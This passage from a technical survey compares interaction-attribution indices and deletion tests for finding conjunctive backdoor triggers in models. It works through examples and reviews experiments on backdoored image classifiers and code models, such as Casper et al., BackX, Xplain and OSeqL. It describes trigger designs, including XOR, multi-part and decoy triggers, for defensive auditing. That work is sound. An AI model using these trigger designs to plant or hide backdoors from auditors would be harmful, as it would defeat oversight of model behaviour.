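$$\sum_{S \subseteq N} \mu(S)\Bigl(v(S) - \sum_{L \subseteq S,\ |L| \le \ell} I(L)\Bigr)^2, \qquad \mu(S) \propto \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}.$$

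The weight is infinite for the full prompt and the fully masked one, so the scores have to match the model's outputs on both exactly, which satisfies the efficiency axiom. Tsai and colleagues prove that only these weights produce scores that satisfy all four extended Shapley axioms.

With three words, the remaining weights are equal, and we can solve the running example by hand. A prompt with one trigger word has a predicted output of $x$, and a prompt with two has $2x + y$. Both should be 0. Efficiency makes $y = 1/3 - x$, so we need to minimise

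$$3x^2 + 3\left(x + \tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2.$$

The solution is $x = -1/6$ and $y = 1/2$, which gives predictions of −1/6 with one word, 1/6 with two and 1 with all three. Shapley-Taylor predicts 0, 1/3 and 1, and its total squared error is twice as large.

The −1/6 corrects for the pair scores, which would otherwise predict too much misbehaviour on prompts with two trigger words. It doesn't mean that the word a suppresses the backdoor. Dhamdhere and colleagues found this kind of negative score misleading, and on their model with a bonus, Faith-Shap also gives each word $1 - c/6$. An auditor who wants to read each score by itself has a reason to prefer Shapley-Taylor, while Faith-Shap is better for predicting what the model will do when words are masked.

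In terms of dividends, Faith-Shap is

$$I_{\text{FS}}(S) = m(S) + (-1)^{\ell-|S|}\,\frac{|S|}{\ell+|S|}\binom{\ell}{|S|} \sum_{R \supset S,\ |R|>\ell} \frac{\binom{|R|-1}{\ell}}{\binom{|R|+\ell-1}{\ell+|S|}}\; m(R).$$

If the regression gives equal, finite weight to every masked prompt, the result is the Faith-Banzhaf index:

$$I_{\text{FB}}(S) = m(S) + (-1)^{\ell-|S|} \sum_{R \supset S,\ |R|>\ell} \frac{1}{2^{|R|-|S|}}\binom{|R|-|S|-1}{\ell-|S|}\; m(R).$$

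It does not satisfy efficiency, but its fit is more even. In the running example, its predictions are off by exactly 1/8 on all eight versions of the prompt, including the full one. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) uses this dividend form to calculate the index for tree models.

The scores for the running example are:

| Index | Each trigger word | Each pair | The triple | Sum of all scores |
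|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi dividend | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Banzhaf interaction index | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 3.25 |
| Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | 0 | 1/3 | not scored | 1 |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | −1/6 | 1/2 | not scored | 1 |
| Faith-Banzhaf, order 2 | −1/4 | 1/2 | not scored | 0.75 |
| Shapley-Taylor or Faith-Shap, order 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The sum for Faith-Banzhaf leaves out its constant term of 1/8.

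### When the maximum order is too low

At order 3, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap both return the dividends, so they assign the whole effect to the trigger. The worked example in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) confirms that the same happens for a two-word trigger at order 2. These indices disagree only when the trigger is longer than the maximum order. In that case, their axioms determine how they express its effect through smaller sets.

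For a strict trigger of $t$ words, each pair of trigger words scores $1/(t-1)$ under the Shapley interaction index, $1/2^{t-2}$ under Banzhaf, $2/(t(t-1))$ under Shapley-Taylor at order 2 and $6/(t(t+1))$ under Faith-Shap at order 2.

| Length of trigger | Shapley interaction | Banzhaf interaction | Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | Faith-Shap, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
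| 5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 0.008 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The Latin trigger in the last section has nine tokens. If it were a strict conjunction of all nine, a pair's Banzhaf score would be less than a hundredth of the full effect, so small that ordinary variation in the model's output could easily hide it. The Shapley interaction index gives the largest pair scores, but the scores of all 36 pairs add up to 4.5 times the actual effect.

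An auditor may still recognise the trigger. By symmetry, all 36 pairs of trigger tokens have the same score, and pairs that include any other token score zero. A group of tokens in which every pair has the same positive score therefore suggests one longer conjunction.

But other rules can produce the same pattern. The next table compares five rules for a prompt with three relevant words, listing the score of each word and then of each pair.

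| Rule | Dividends (single, pair, triple) | Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | Faith-Shap, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires with all three words | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1/3 | −1/6, 1/2 |
| Fires with at least two | 0, 1, −2 | 0, 1/3 | 1/3, 0 |
| Fires with at least one | 1, −1, 1 | 1, −2/3 | 5/6, −1/2 |
| Fires with an odd number | 1, −2, 4 | 1, −2/3 | 1/3, 0 |
| Each word adds 1/3 | 1/3, 0, 0 | 1/3, 0 | 1/3, 0 |

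At order 2, Shapley-Taylor gives words and pairs of words the same scores whether a backdoor needs all three words or any two. Kulumba and colleagues' experiments did not determine which of these rules the Latin trigger follows. The dividend of the triple would distinguish them, since it is 1 if the backdoor needs all three words and −2 if it needs any two.

Faith-Shap gives these two rules different scores, but it gives the same scores to "at least two" and to a model with no interactions, where each word adds 1/3. The auditor can tell the last two apart by checking the scores' predictions against the model's real outputs. The scores predict an output of 1/3 with one word and 2/3 with two. This is correct for the model with no interactions, but under the "at least two" rule the real outputs are 0 and 1. A poor fit is a sign that the model has interactions above the maximum order.

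Dhamdhere and colleagues use the "at least two" rule, which they call the majority function, to argue for their own index, Shapley-Taylor. The Shapley interaction index gives every pair 0 and the triple −2, which they find unintuitive. But the −2 makes sense as a correction. Each pair is enough to fire the backdoor, so each has a dividend of 1. When all three words are present, the pairs add up to 3, and the triple's −2 brings the total back to 1. Shapley-Taylor avoids the −2 at order 2, but it then can't distinguish this rule from a strict conjunction.

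### AND terms and OR terms

For a pair of features, *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018) describes a positive index as a sign of conjunctive behaviour and a negative one as a sign of disjunctive behaviour, where either feature is enough. For larger sets, the sign no longer reliably distinguishes the two. In the table above, the triple has a dividend of 1 both when the backdoor needs all three words and when any one of them is enough.

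An OR also has many nonzero dividends. If any of $k$ words is enough to fire a backdoor, every nonempty subset of them has a dividend of 1 if its size is odd and −1 if it is even. With ten words, this simple rule has 1,023 nonzero dividends, because each dividend describes an AND. When two words are present, their individual dividends count the backdoor twice, so the pair's dividend must be −1. The dividend of each larger set likewise corrects the total from its smaller subsets.

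Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, add a second kind of term. An AND interaction is the ordinary dividend, whose effect disappears when any word in the set is masked. An OR interaction disappears only when all of them are. Their example is a film review that calls a movie "boring and disappointing", where either word makes the review negative. For a nonempty set, the OR interaction is

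$$I_{\text{OR}}(S) = -\sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(N \setminus L).$$

An OR interaction is a dividend computed by removing words from the full prompt instead of adding them to an empty one. The ten-word OR then needs one term instead of 1,023. But a strict AND of ten words would need 1,023 OR terms, so neither kind of term alone gives a short description of a model that contains both.

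Li and Zhang therefore split the value function into two parts, $v = v_{\text{AND}} + v_{\text{OR}}$, and describe each part with its own kind of term. Many splits reproduce the model's output exactly. They choose the one with the smallest total effect size,

$$\min \sum_{S} |I_{\text{AND}}(S)| + \sum_{S} |I_{\text{OR}}(S)|,$$

which tends to leave few nonzero terms. They can shorten the list further by allowing a small error on each masked input, for instance 5% of the difference between the outputs on the full and the fully masked input.

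The AND-OR account suits models with several triggers. Suppose a prompt contains all three of Sivapiromrat and colleagues' trigger phrases, and we treat each phrase as one player. If any one phrase is enough to activate the backdoor, the ordinary account has seven dividends, while the AND-OR account has one term that names all three phrases. It doesn't help with every rule. A rule that requires at least two of the three phrases takes four terms whether we write it with ANDs or with ORs.

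### Parity

The worst case for dividends is parity, where the backdoor fires if an odd number of the $k$ relevant words are present. With two words, this is the XOR trigger that Zhang and colleagues tried. Each word has a dividend of 1. When both words are present, the output is 0 but the single words add up to 2, so the pair gets −2. With three words, the single words contribute 3 and the pairs contribute −6, so the triple gets 4 to bring the output to 1.

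The general formula is

$$m(S) = (-1)^{|S|+1}\, 2^{|S|-1}$$

for every nonempty subset of the $k$ words. The sign alternates, and the size doubles with each added word. For ten words, the largest dividend is −512, and the absolute values of all 1,023 dividends add up to 29,524, although the output is never anything but 0 or 1. A small error in a low-order dividend could easily be lost among such numbers, and leaving out the high orders would ruin the prediction for the full prompt.

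The formula follows from the relation between dividends and Fourier coefficients. A Fourier coefficient is the weight of a parity function when we write the value function as a sum of parities instead of a sum of ANDs. Kang and colleagues give the conversion, with $F(R)$ as the coefficient of the set $R$:

$$m(S) = (-2)^{|S|} \sum_{R \supseteq S} F(R).$$

The parity of $k$ words has only two nonzero Fourier coefficients, the constant and −1/2 on the complete set. Every nonempty subset $S$ therefore has a dividend of $(-2)^{|S|}$ times −1/2, which is the formula above. A conjunction has a single dividend but many Fourier coefficients. For example, the AND of three words has eight, each of magnitude 1/8.

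The large dividends also depend on how inputs are masked. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that outputs the parity of three random bits. To remove a bit, they replace it with random values and average the outputs. If even one bit is random, the average is 1/2, so the score stays at 1/2 until all three bits are known and then jumps to 0 or 1. With this masking, the only nonzero dividend apart from the constant is +1/2 or −1/2 on the triple, so parity looks like a conjunction.

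Aghilar and colleagues use this case to argue against pair scores in general. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair +1/4 or −1/4, which suggests pairwise effects where there are none. They report that Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give each pair zero, which hides the joint effect from anyone who looks only at pairs. But those zeros require a maximum order of at least 3, where the triple gets its own score. At order 2, the pair scores have magnitude 1/6 under Shapley-Taylor and 1/4 under Faith-Shap, because efficiency requires the scores to sum to the total effect and the triple has no score.

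Their alternative gives each feature three numbers, for its unique, redundant and synergistic contributions. On the three-bit parity, each bit has a synergistic contribution of 1/2 and unique and redundant contributions of zero. These scores correctly show that no bit works alone, but a feature's three numbers don't identify which other features it works with. To recover a conjunctive trigger, an auditor needs to know which words belong together.

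## What do interaction scores add to deletion tests and Shapley values?

If a prompt contains one strict conjunctive trigger, interaction scores add very little. An auditor who has the prompt can find the trigger words by masking parts of it and checking whether the backdoor still fires. Interaction scores become useful when the prompt can fire the backdoor in more than one way. Masking any single word may then have no effect, and the Shapley values can be identical to those of a very different trigger.

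### Finding one conjunction by deletion

Suppose the trigger words a, b and c from the running example are in a prompt of 1,000 words. The simplest deletion test masks one word at a time. Only masking a, b or c stops the backdoor, so 1,000 runs identify the whole trigger. Scoring every set of three words separately would take far longer, because the prompt contains 166,167,000 of them.

Masking many words at once is faster still. The auditor looks for the shortest opening stretch of the prompt that stops the backdoor when masked. The last word of that stretch must be a trigger word. Each run halves the range of possible lengths, so the search takes about ten runs ($2^{10}$ is 1,024). The auditor then leaves that word unmasked and searches for the next one. Finding all three words takes about 30 runs. One more run, with only those three words unmasked, confirms that the trigger is complete.

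This is a form of group testing, which Robert Dorfman introduced in 1943 to find the few defective members of a large population. Programmers use a similar method, delta debugging, to cut a failing input down to the part that causes the failure. *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (Erginbas, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of group testing that finds $k$ members among $n$ in a number of tests proportional to $k \log(n/k)$.

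No method could do much better. *The Query Channel* (2026) treats masking as a communication problem, where the message is which features matter. Identifying one of 166,167,000 triples takes $\log_2 166{,}167{,}000 \approx 27.3$ bits. A run that shows only whether the backdoor fired provides at most one bit, so no method can guarantee finding the triple in fewer than 28 runs.

Once the auditor has the three words, eight runs cover all their subsets, with the rest of the prompt masked. These runs give every dividend exactly and show whether the rule is a strict AND. For a single conjunction, the alternative to an interaction method is therefore a procedure that takes about 40 runs. If the model's output is partly random, the auditor needs more runs, since one misleading output can make the search continue in the wrong half of the prompt.

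### Two pairs of words

Now suppose the backdoor fires if a prompt contains both a and b, or both c and d, and this prompt contains all four. If the auditor masks any one word, the pair without that word still fires the backdoor. A test that masks one word at a time therefore finds no effect.

The auditor does better by masking words one at a time and leaving each one masked if the backdoor still fires. This search ends with one complete pair, such as c and d, which looks like an ordinary two-word trigger. To find the other pair, the auditor has to restore the prompt, mask only c, see that the backdoor still fires, and search again.

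Checking that no other trigger remains is harder. The auditor has to disable both known pairs by masking one word from each, which can be done in four ways. The auditor has to try all four, because an overlooked pair such as {a, c} would fire the backdoor only if both of its words remained. With ten known pairs, there are 1,024 ways.

Shapley values do give nonzero scores to the four words, but they don't show how the words combine. We can work them out from the dividends. As a polynomial, the value function is

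$$v = x_a x_b + x_c x_d - x_a x_b x_c x_d.$$

The last term is there because the backdoor fires only once when both pairs are complete. The dividends are therefore 1 for {a, b}, 1 for {c, d} and −1 for all four words. John Harsanyi proved that the Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the members of its set, a result that Ren and colleagues use to connect the two measures. The word a gets half of the first dividend and a quarter of the last:

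$$\phi_a = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

By symmetry, b, c and d also get 1/4 each. If the backdoor instead required all four words, there would be a single dividend of 1, and each word would again get 1/4.

The Shapley interaction index separates the two triggers. Each pair gets its own dividend plus a third of the four-word dividend. For the two-pairs trigger, this gives

$$I(\{a,b\}) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{2}{3}, \qquad I(\{a,c\}) = -\tfrac{1}{3}.$$

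The first score is positive because a and b work only together. The second is negative because a and c belong to different pairs, either of which can trigger the backdoor, so completing one pair makes the words in the other matter less. If the backdoor requires all four words, every pair of words has a score of 1/3.

The next table adds two more rules for the same four words.

| The backdoor fires with | Effect of masking one word | Shapley value of each word | Interaction within {a, b} and {c, d} | Interaction of the other pairs |
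|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four words | Stops the backdoor | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Both a and b, or both c and d | None | 1/4 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| At least two of the words | None | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| At least one of the words | None | 1/4 | −1/3 | −1/3 |

Deletion tests and Shapley values together can't distinguish the last three rules, but the pair scores can. Banzhaf values are slightly more useful here than Shapley values because they don't have to add up to a fixed total. Each word's Banzhaf value is 1/8 if the backdoor needs all four words, but it is 3/8 both for the two-pairs trigger and for a trigger that needs any two of the words.

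No other single-feature attribution based only on the value function would show which words belong together. The four words have interchangeable roles in the two-pairs trigger, so they all get the same score. Four words can be divided into two pairs in three ways, and equal scores don't show which division is correct.

Some pairwise scores fail here too. *How does This Interaction Affect Me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) introduced ArchDetect, which computes each pair's discrete derivative in only two contexts, first with every other word present and then with every other word masked. It squares the two derivatives and averages them. The derivatives are 0 and 1 for {a, b} and −1 and 0 for {a, c}, so both pairs score 1/2. Every pair also scores 1/2 when the backdoor needs all four words. An auditor could still separate the two triggers by looking at the derivatives before they are squared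 and averaged.

### Long triggers

Deletion also has an advantage on long triggers. If a strict conjunction has $k$ words, masking any one of them lowers the output from 1 to 0, whatever $k$ is. Each word's Shapley value, $1/k$, and Banzhaf value, $1/2^{k-1}$, shrink as $k$ grows.

| Words in the trigger | Drop when one word is masked | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
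| 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.002 |

Each trigger word's Shapley value shrinks as the trigger gets longer because the words split a fixed total. With ten trigger words, an ordinary word that raises the score by 0.15 on its own would rank above every one of them. The Banzhaf value shrinks much faster because it averages over all contexts equally, and a trigger word matters only if the other nine are present. If the auditor masks each word with probability 1/2, only about two in a thousand masked prompts contain those nine, so an estimate from a thousand random masks would depend on about two of them.

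Pair scores also shrink, as the last section showed, so an auditor gets only a slightly stronger signal by scoring pairs instead of single words.

Tsang and colleagues tested how well several detectors find interacting pairs of features in artificial functions with 40 features. They measured AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random interacting pair above a random non-interacting one, so guessing gives 0.5. On a function with two overlapping conjunctions of 20 features each, where every feature also had an effect of its own, the Shapley interaction index scored 0.50, Shapley-Taylor 0.55 and ArchDetect 1.0. On another function, made of products of two features, all three scored 1.0.

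The Shapley interaction index probably scored low because of estimation error. Its exact value is positive for every pair inside one of the long conjunctions and zero for every other pair, so exact scores would have ranked the pairs perfectly. ArchDetect avoids the problem because it always includes the context with every other feature present. In that context, a pair's derivative keeps its full size however long the conjunction is, because the rest of the conjunction is present. Single-word deletion works for the same reason.

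### When an XOR trigger doesn't fire

When a prompt contains both words of an XOR trigger, the two cancel out and the model behaves normally. Each word's Shapley value is $1 - 2/2 = 0$, because the dividends are 1 for each word and −2 for the pair. The scores from any method that satisfies efficiency must add up to zero here, because the output is the same with all words present as with all words masked.

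The pair's interaction score of −2 is far from zero, but deletion would also expose the trigger, because masking either word makes the backdoor fire. However, the auditor has no reason to run any test on this prompt rather than on the millions of other normal-looking prompts.

Suppose instead that the auditor has two triggered prompts, one containing the word a and the other containing b. Putting both words into one prompt shows whether they are independent triggers. If either word is enough, the backdoor still fires and the pair's dividend is −1. If the trigger is an XOR, the backdoor does not fire and the dividend is −2.

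A parity rule on three words, a, b and c, can look like a conjunction. Under parity, the backdoor fires if an odd number of the words are present, so it fires on a prompt with all three and stops if the auditor masks any one. The Shapley values are 1/3 each, as they are for a strict AND. If the search by halves masks a and b together, c is left and the backdoor fires, so the search wrongly rules out a and b and reports c as the whole trigger. The Shapley interaction index distinguishes the two rules, since each pair scores 0 under parity and 1/2 under a strict AND. An auditor who had found all three words by single deletions could also distinguish the rules by testing all eight subsets of the words.

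### What the impossibility theorems rule out

There are also general limits on what attribution scores can show. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau and colleagues (2022) prove that if the class of possible models is moderately rich, using a complete and linear attribution method to infer how a model behaves may do no better than random guessing. Completeness is another name for efficiency, and SHAP satisfies both conditions.

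For example, a model might have a single numerical feature. The feature's SHAP value is then the model's output on the given input minus its average output. Two such models can match on both numbers, and so have the same SHAP value, even though a small increase in the feature raises one model's output and lowers the other's. A user therefore can't tell from the SHAP value which way the output will move.

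Interaction scores don't help with this problem. The proof by Bilodeau and colleagues uses models that add up a separate function of each feature. Such models have no interactions, so every interaction score is zero. Two of these models with the same SHAP values but opposite behaviour therefore also have the same interaction scores.

But an auditor with a triggered prompt usually only wants to know which words in that prompt form the trigger. The theorem requires features with a continuous range or many possible values, which lets a model's behaviour vary near the input without changing the scores. In the masking game, each word is either present or masked, and two different value functions can't have the same dividends. The theorem therefore doesn't prevent interaction scores from identifying the trigger in this prompt. That doesn't mean the scores apply to other prompts, such as one where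 a different word replaces c.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) study that further step in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the prediction alone would have allowed. For decision trees of unlimited depth, SHAP values are uninformative in this sense, even if the model only adds up trees that each use one feature. They become informative when the tree's depth has a known limit, because a tree with few branches can't behave arbitrarily on other inputs. An auditor of a large language model has no comparably simple limit to rely on.

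Günther and colleagues also prove that one kind of explanation is informative for trees of any depth. This kind is a rule that guarantees the same classification for every input whose features meet its conditions, such as "The model misbehaves whenever a, b and c are present." After finding the three words, the auditor can test the rule by inserting them into other prompts. These tests can't prove that the rule has no exceptions, but they provide evidence about other prompts, which interaction scores on the original prompt don't.

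Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and that ranking a correlated pair amounts to a coin flip. Trigger words can be strongly correlated, as "instantly" and "frankly" were in the composite attack without counterexamples. But an auditor with one fixed model can mask each word separately and see which one that model uses.

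*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) studies how well a sum of scores can match the change in output from inserting or deleting features, and its result favours scoring groups of features. In the running example, deleting one, two or all three trigger words always lowers the output by 1. Single-word scores would have to be 1 for each word and also add up to 1 for each pair, which is impossible. The best compromise gives each word 1/2, and its absolute errors over the seven possible deletions add up to 2. A single score of 1 for the group {a, b, c}, applied whenever any of the three words is missing, gives no errors.

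You et al. prove that for any polynomial with $m$ terms, $m$ groups are enough to eliminate the error. For single-feature scores, they calculate that the smallest possible total error grows exponentially with the number of features. The average error per deletion doesn't necessarily grow, because the number of possible deletions also grows exponentially. None of these theorems establishes how often attribution methods fail on real triggers, which has to be measured experimentally.

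### Choosing which inputs to run

The impossibility theorems limit what someone can infer from a list of scores, not what an auditor can learn by running the model on well-chosen inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues make this distinction and prove that repeated runs can answer questions about a model's behaviour that attribution scores can't. Single-word deletion and the search by halves are simple examples of such repeated runs.

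Some interaction methods also design their masks. Kang and colleagues pick masking patterns that mix the Fourier coefficients in a known way, so they can separate the large ones afterwards. They then fit an approximate value function to the results and read the interactions from it. The masks don't depend on earlier results, so the auditor can run them all in parallel.

Erginbas and colleagues have a stronger guarantee for dividends. If a value function has $s$ nonzero dividends, each on a set of at most $d$ words, their method finds all of them exactly in a number of runs proportional to $s\,d \log(n/d)$. The method first masks a group of words, which lowers the output by the sum of all dividends on sets that include at least one word from the group. If the sum is zero, the method discards those sets. Otherwise, it divides them further until only one set remains, and it subtracts each dividend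 it finds from later results.

This guarantee assumes that nonzero dividends don't cancel when the method adds them up, but with the two-pairs trigger they can. If the auditor masks a, the relevant dividends are 1 for {a, b} and −1 for the set of all four words. They sum to zero, so the method discards both sets and finds only {c, d}. With other test groups it might find {a, b} instead, but it would never report both pairs. An auditor could get the same result by deleting words until only one pair was left.

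Erginbas and colleagues leave open whether an efficient method could work without this assumption. They also note that the number of runs needed to find every combination can grow exponentially with their size if each run shows only whether at least one combination is complete. If the output instead rose by 1 for each complete pair, the four-word dividend would be zero and the method would find both pairs.

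## How well do single-feature attributions find triggers in experiments?

Single-feature attribution has worked almost perfectly in some experiments with backdoored models and poorly in others. It did best when the trigger was one word or one line of code. It often did badly when the trigger was a patch in an image and the method had to score every pixel. Nearly all of these experiments used single-part triggers, so they don't test how well attribution finds conjunctive triggers. One 2024 study built a backdoor that needed two image patches, but the researchers judged the attributions by eye.

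Backdoors are useful for testing attribution because the person who planted the trigger knows which part of the input changed the output, whereas nobody knows this for ordinary predictions. The best result is from 2026, but most of the tests date from 2020 to 2024 and used models that are small by current standards, so they are more useful as history than as a guide to today's models.

### Sixteen methods and an edge detector

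Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 backdoors in a ResNet50 image classifier. Four of the triggers were pictures pasted into the image, such as a smiley or a clownfish. Four changed the style of the whole image, and four were ordinary objects such as a fork.

Casper and colleagues tested attribution only on the pasted pictures, which covered about 8% of each image. Each of sixteen methods produced a map with a score for every pixel, and they measured the correlation between the map and the pasted picture's true location. They used 100 images and repeated the test on a second classifier, VGG19. For comparison, they ran an edge detector, which marks outlines in the image without using the model.

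Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Occlusion covers one region of the image at a time and records how the output changes, so it is the image version of the single-word deletion test. Five other methods, including plain gradients and sampled Shapley values, beat the edge detector on average, but not by much. The other ten, including KernelSHAP, did not. Since KernelSHAP and sampled Shapley values estimate the same quantity, their difference probably comes from estimation error or settings.

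The metric may also have favoured occlusion. It treats the whole patch as the correct answer, but a model may rely on only part of it. In *TrojanZoo*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) planted nine-pixel triggers and then ran Neural Cleanse, a defence that searches for the smallest change that makes a model choose the attacker's class. For the simplest attack, Neural Cleanse recovered patterns of about five pixels on average. A map that marked only those five pixels would correlate less with the full patch than one that marked all nine. Occlusion covers whole blocks of pixels, so its maps look more like a solid patch.

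Half of the patch and style backdoors are close to conjunctive. For example, a green star makes the model label a wallet as an orangutan, but it should have no effect on other images. For every poisoned wallet, Casper and colleagues added the star to an image from another class and kept that image's correct label, like the counterexamples in the composite attack. The trigger is therefore a star and a wallet together. The finished backdoor worked on 98% of wallets. But the attribution test counted only the patch as correct, so a method would have got no credit for also marking the wallet.

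Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion can perform poorly with sets of features. This weakness shouldn't matter for a single strict conjunction, but it would matter if the image contained a second complete trigger, as in the two-pairs example in the last section.

They also tested nine feature-synthesis methods, which construct or select pictures that push the model towards a chosen class and don't need a triggered input. For each method, 100 people looked at the pictures and tried to pick the real trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. On average, no method helped people choose correctly more than half the time, and none generally worked for the style triggers.

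Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis tools "do more with less". The tools do work with less information, but a success rate in a multiple-choice survey isn't comparable with a correlation between maps. For backdoors like the star and the wallet, Casper and colleagues also ran most of the synthesis methods on images of the right class, which supplied one half of the conjunction, so only the other half had to be found.

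### Restoring the highest-scoring pixels

*Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) tests attribution methods by using them to remove the trigger. The benchmark, BackX, starts with two copies of an image, one clean and one with the trigger. An attribution method ranks the pixels of the triggered copy, and BackX replaces the highest-ranked ones with pixels from the clean copy. If the method has found the trigger, the attack success rate should fall and the model should return to its original answer. BackX also reports trigger recall, the share of the trigger's pixels that the method ranked highly.

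Yang and colleagues used ResNet classifiers for small photographs, traffic signs and ImageNet pictures. Their triggers were either a fixed watermark with adjustable visibility or an invisible pattern that a separate network computed for each image, and neither kind was conjunctive.

Yang and colleagues compared nine methods, all based on gradients or the model's internal activations. Methods that score each pixel directly generally did better than class activation maps, which start with a coarse map from inside the network and enlarge it. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, was among the best at locating the trigger. They left out occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which they consider unreliable and computationally intensive, so their results aren't evidence for or against the good result for occlusion.

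Yang and colleagues found that the same method could do well or badly depending on how they used it. Ignoring the sign of each attribution score improved the results of gradient methods but had varying effects on other methods. The results also depended on whether the method explained the model's raw score for a class or the probability of that class.

More visible triggers were not easier to locate. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model learns a clear trigger easily, so it doesn't need to adjust its weights as finely to detect it. Changing the share of poisoned training images also made little difference to how easily triggers were located. Because the experiments varied one property at a time, they give unusually direct evidence about what makes a trigger hard to find.

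On ImageNet, the invisible triggers were so fragile that restoring randomly chosen pixels often removed their effect. Yang and colleagues dropped this condition because even random attributions could pass the test. A conjunctive trigger would cause a similar problem. If a backdoor needs two patches, restoring either one stops it, so a method that found only one would get a perfect score on attack success rate. Trigger recall would reveal the mistake, since the method would have missed half of the trigger.

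### Two patches that work only together

Kumari, Pegoraro and colleagues (2024), in *Xplain*, studied integrated gradients and other path methods. These methods gradually change a baseline, often a black image, into the real input and add up the gradients along the way. For a model score $f$, an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, the integrated gradients score of pixel $i$ is

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

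Kumari and colleagues argue that such methods miss the associations between a trigger and the rest of the image. Each pixel gets its own score, so the map can't show which pixels work together. The baseline can also hide part of a trigger. If the baseline is black, a black pixel gets a score of zero because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero, even if the backdoor depends on it. The output can also saturate, meaning it stops changing partway along the path. The gradients after that point are small and mostly add noise.

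We can check what this means for a conjunction by reducing the image to two patches. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ rise from 0, when a patch is absent, to 1, when it is fully visible, and let the output be $x_1x_2$. When both patches are present, each gets a score of

$$\int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

which is also its Shapley value. If the second patch is absent, the gradient for the first is zero along the whole path, so its score is zero too. In this idealised model, integrated gradients find both patches and correctly ignore a patch that appears alone.

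Xplain, the proposed alternative, adds random noise to the images along the path and includes the baseline a second time. With a black baseline, the path ends at a noisy image about twice as bright as the original. The scores therefore partly describe images other than the one the auditor wants to explain.

Kumari and colleagues compared Xplain with integrated gradients and three variants on backdoored ResNet classifiers. The trigger patches covered 0.45% or 0.9% of the image. When the trigger was a single cross, Xplain, integrated gradients and one variant, Left-IG, all highlighted it well. When the image contained a cross and a star, Xplain highlighted both, while the other methods usually missed at least one.

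Kumari and colleagues then trained a model with a true trigger and a harmless decoy. The decoy caused misclassification 0.02% of the time and the true trigger 98.35%. They report that all the other methods gave the decoy too much importance on images with both patches. But in the training images they describe, the true trigger always appeared with the decoy, so a rule that required both would also fit the data. The paper's label for the 98.35% suggests that it comes from images with only the true trigger, but they don't state this explicitly. If those images also contained the decoy, the decoy might be part of the trigger, and the other methods could be right to highlight it.

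The last experiment used a real conjunction of two patches. With small patches, one alone caused misclassification 2.42% of the time and the other 3.39%, but both together caused it 98.94% of the time. If clean images almost never get the attacker's label, the joint effect is about 93 percentage points, compared with about 92 for larger patches. This is close to the joint effect in the composite attack on LLaMA-7B with counterexamples.

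Kumari and colleagues report that only Xplain identified the relationship between the two patches and was not misled when one appeared alone. They give no score for this comparison, such as the share of images on which each method marked both patches. Their table of numerical results uses ordinary ImageNet images and measures how well each method identifies the pixels that matter for classification. Xplain came first in all 12 comparisons, but none of them measures how well a method finds triggers.

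A single patch could also raise the score of the attacker's class without changing the label. It would then deserve some credit, and a map of that score would correctly highlight it.

From these rates, the two patches have Shapley values of about 49 and 50 percentage points. Covering either patch lowers the attack success rate by more than 95 points, so deletion should find both easily, but the Shapley values alone can't show that the trigger is a conjunction.

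Kumari and colleagues propose a separate sensitivity score to study relationships between features. It divides each feature's attribution by the feature's value and measures how closely these ratios vary together. This isn't an interaction index, because two features can have similar attributions without depending on each other, for example when each independently contributes half of the output.

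### Deleting lines of code

Deletion works well when the whole trigger fits on one line. *Occlusion-based Detection of Trojan-triggering Inputs in Large Language Models of Code* (Hussain, Rabin and colleagues, 2023) tested a method called OSeqL on five models, including CodeBERT and CodeT5. The models judged either whether C code was vulnerable or whether two pieces of Java code did the same thing.

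In one example, the line "int capacity = 5333;", which has no effect on what the program does, makes a poisoned CodeBERT model label vulnerable code as safe. OSeqL removes each line in turn, reruns the model and looks for an unusually large change in its output. If removing a line causes such a change and also reverses the model's answer, OSeqL reports that line as the likely trigger. When several lines qualify, it reports the one with the largest effect.

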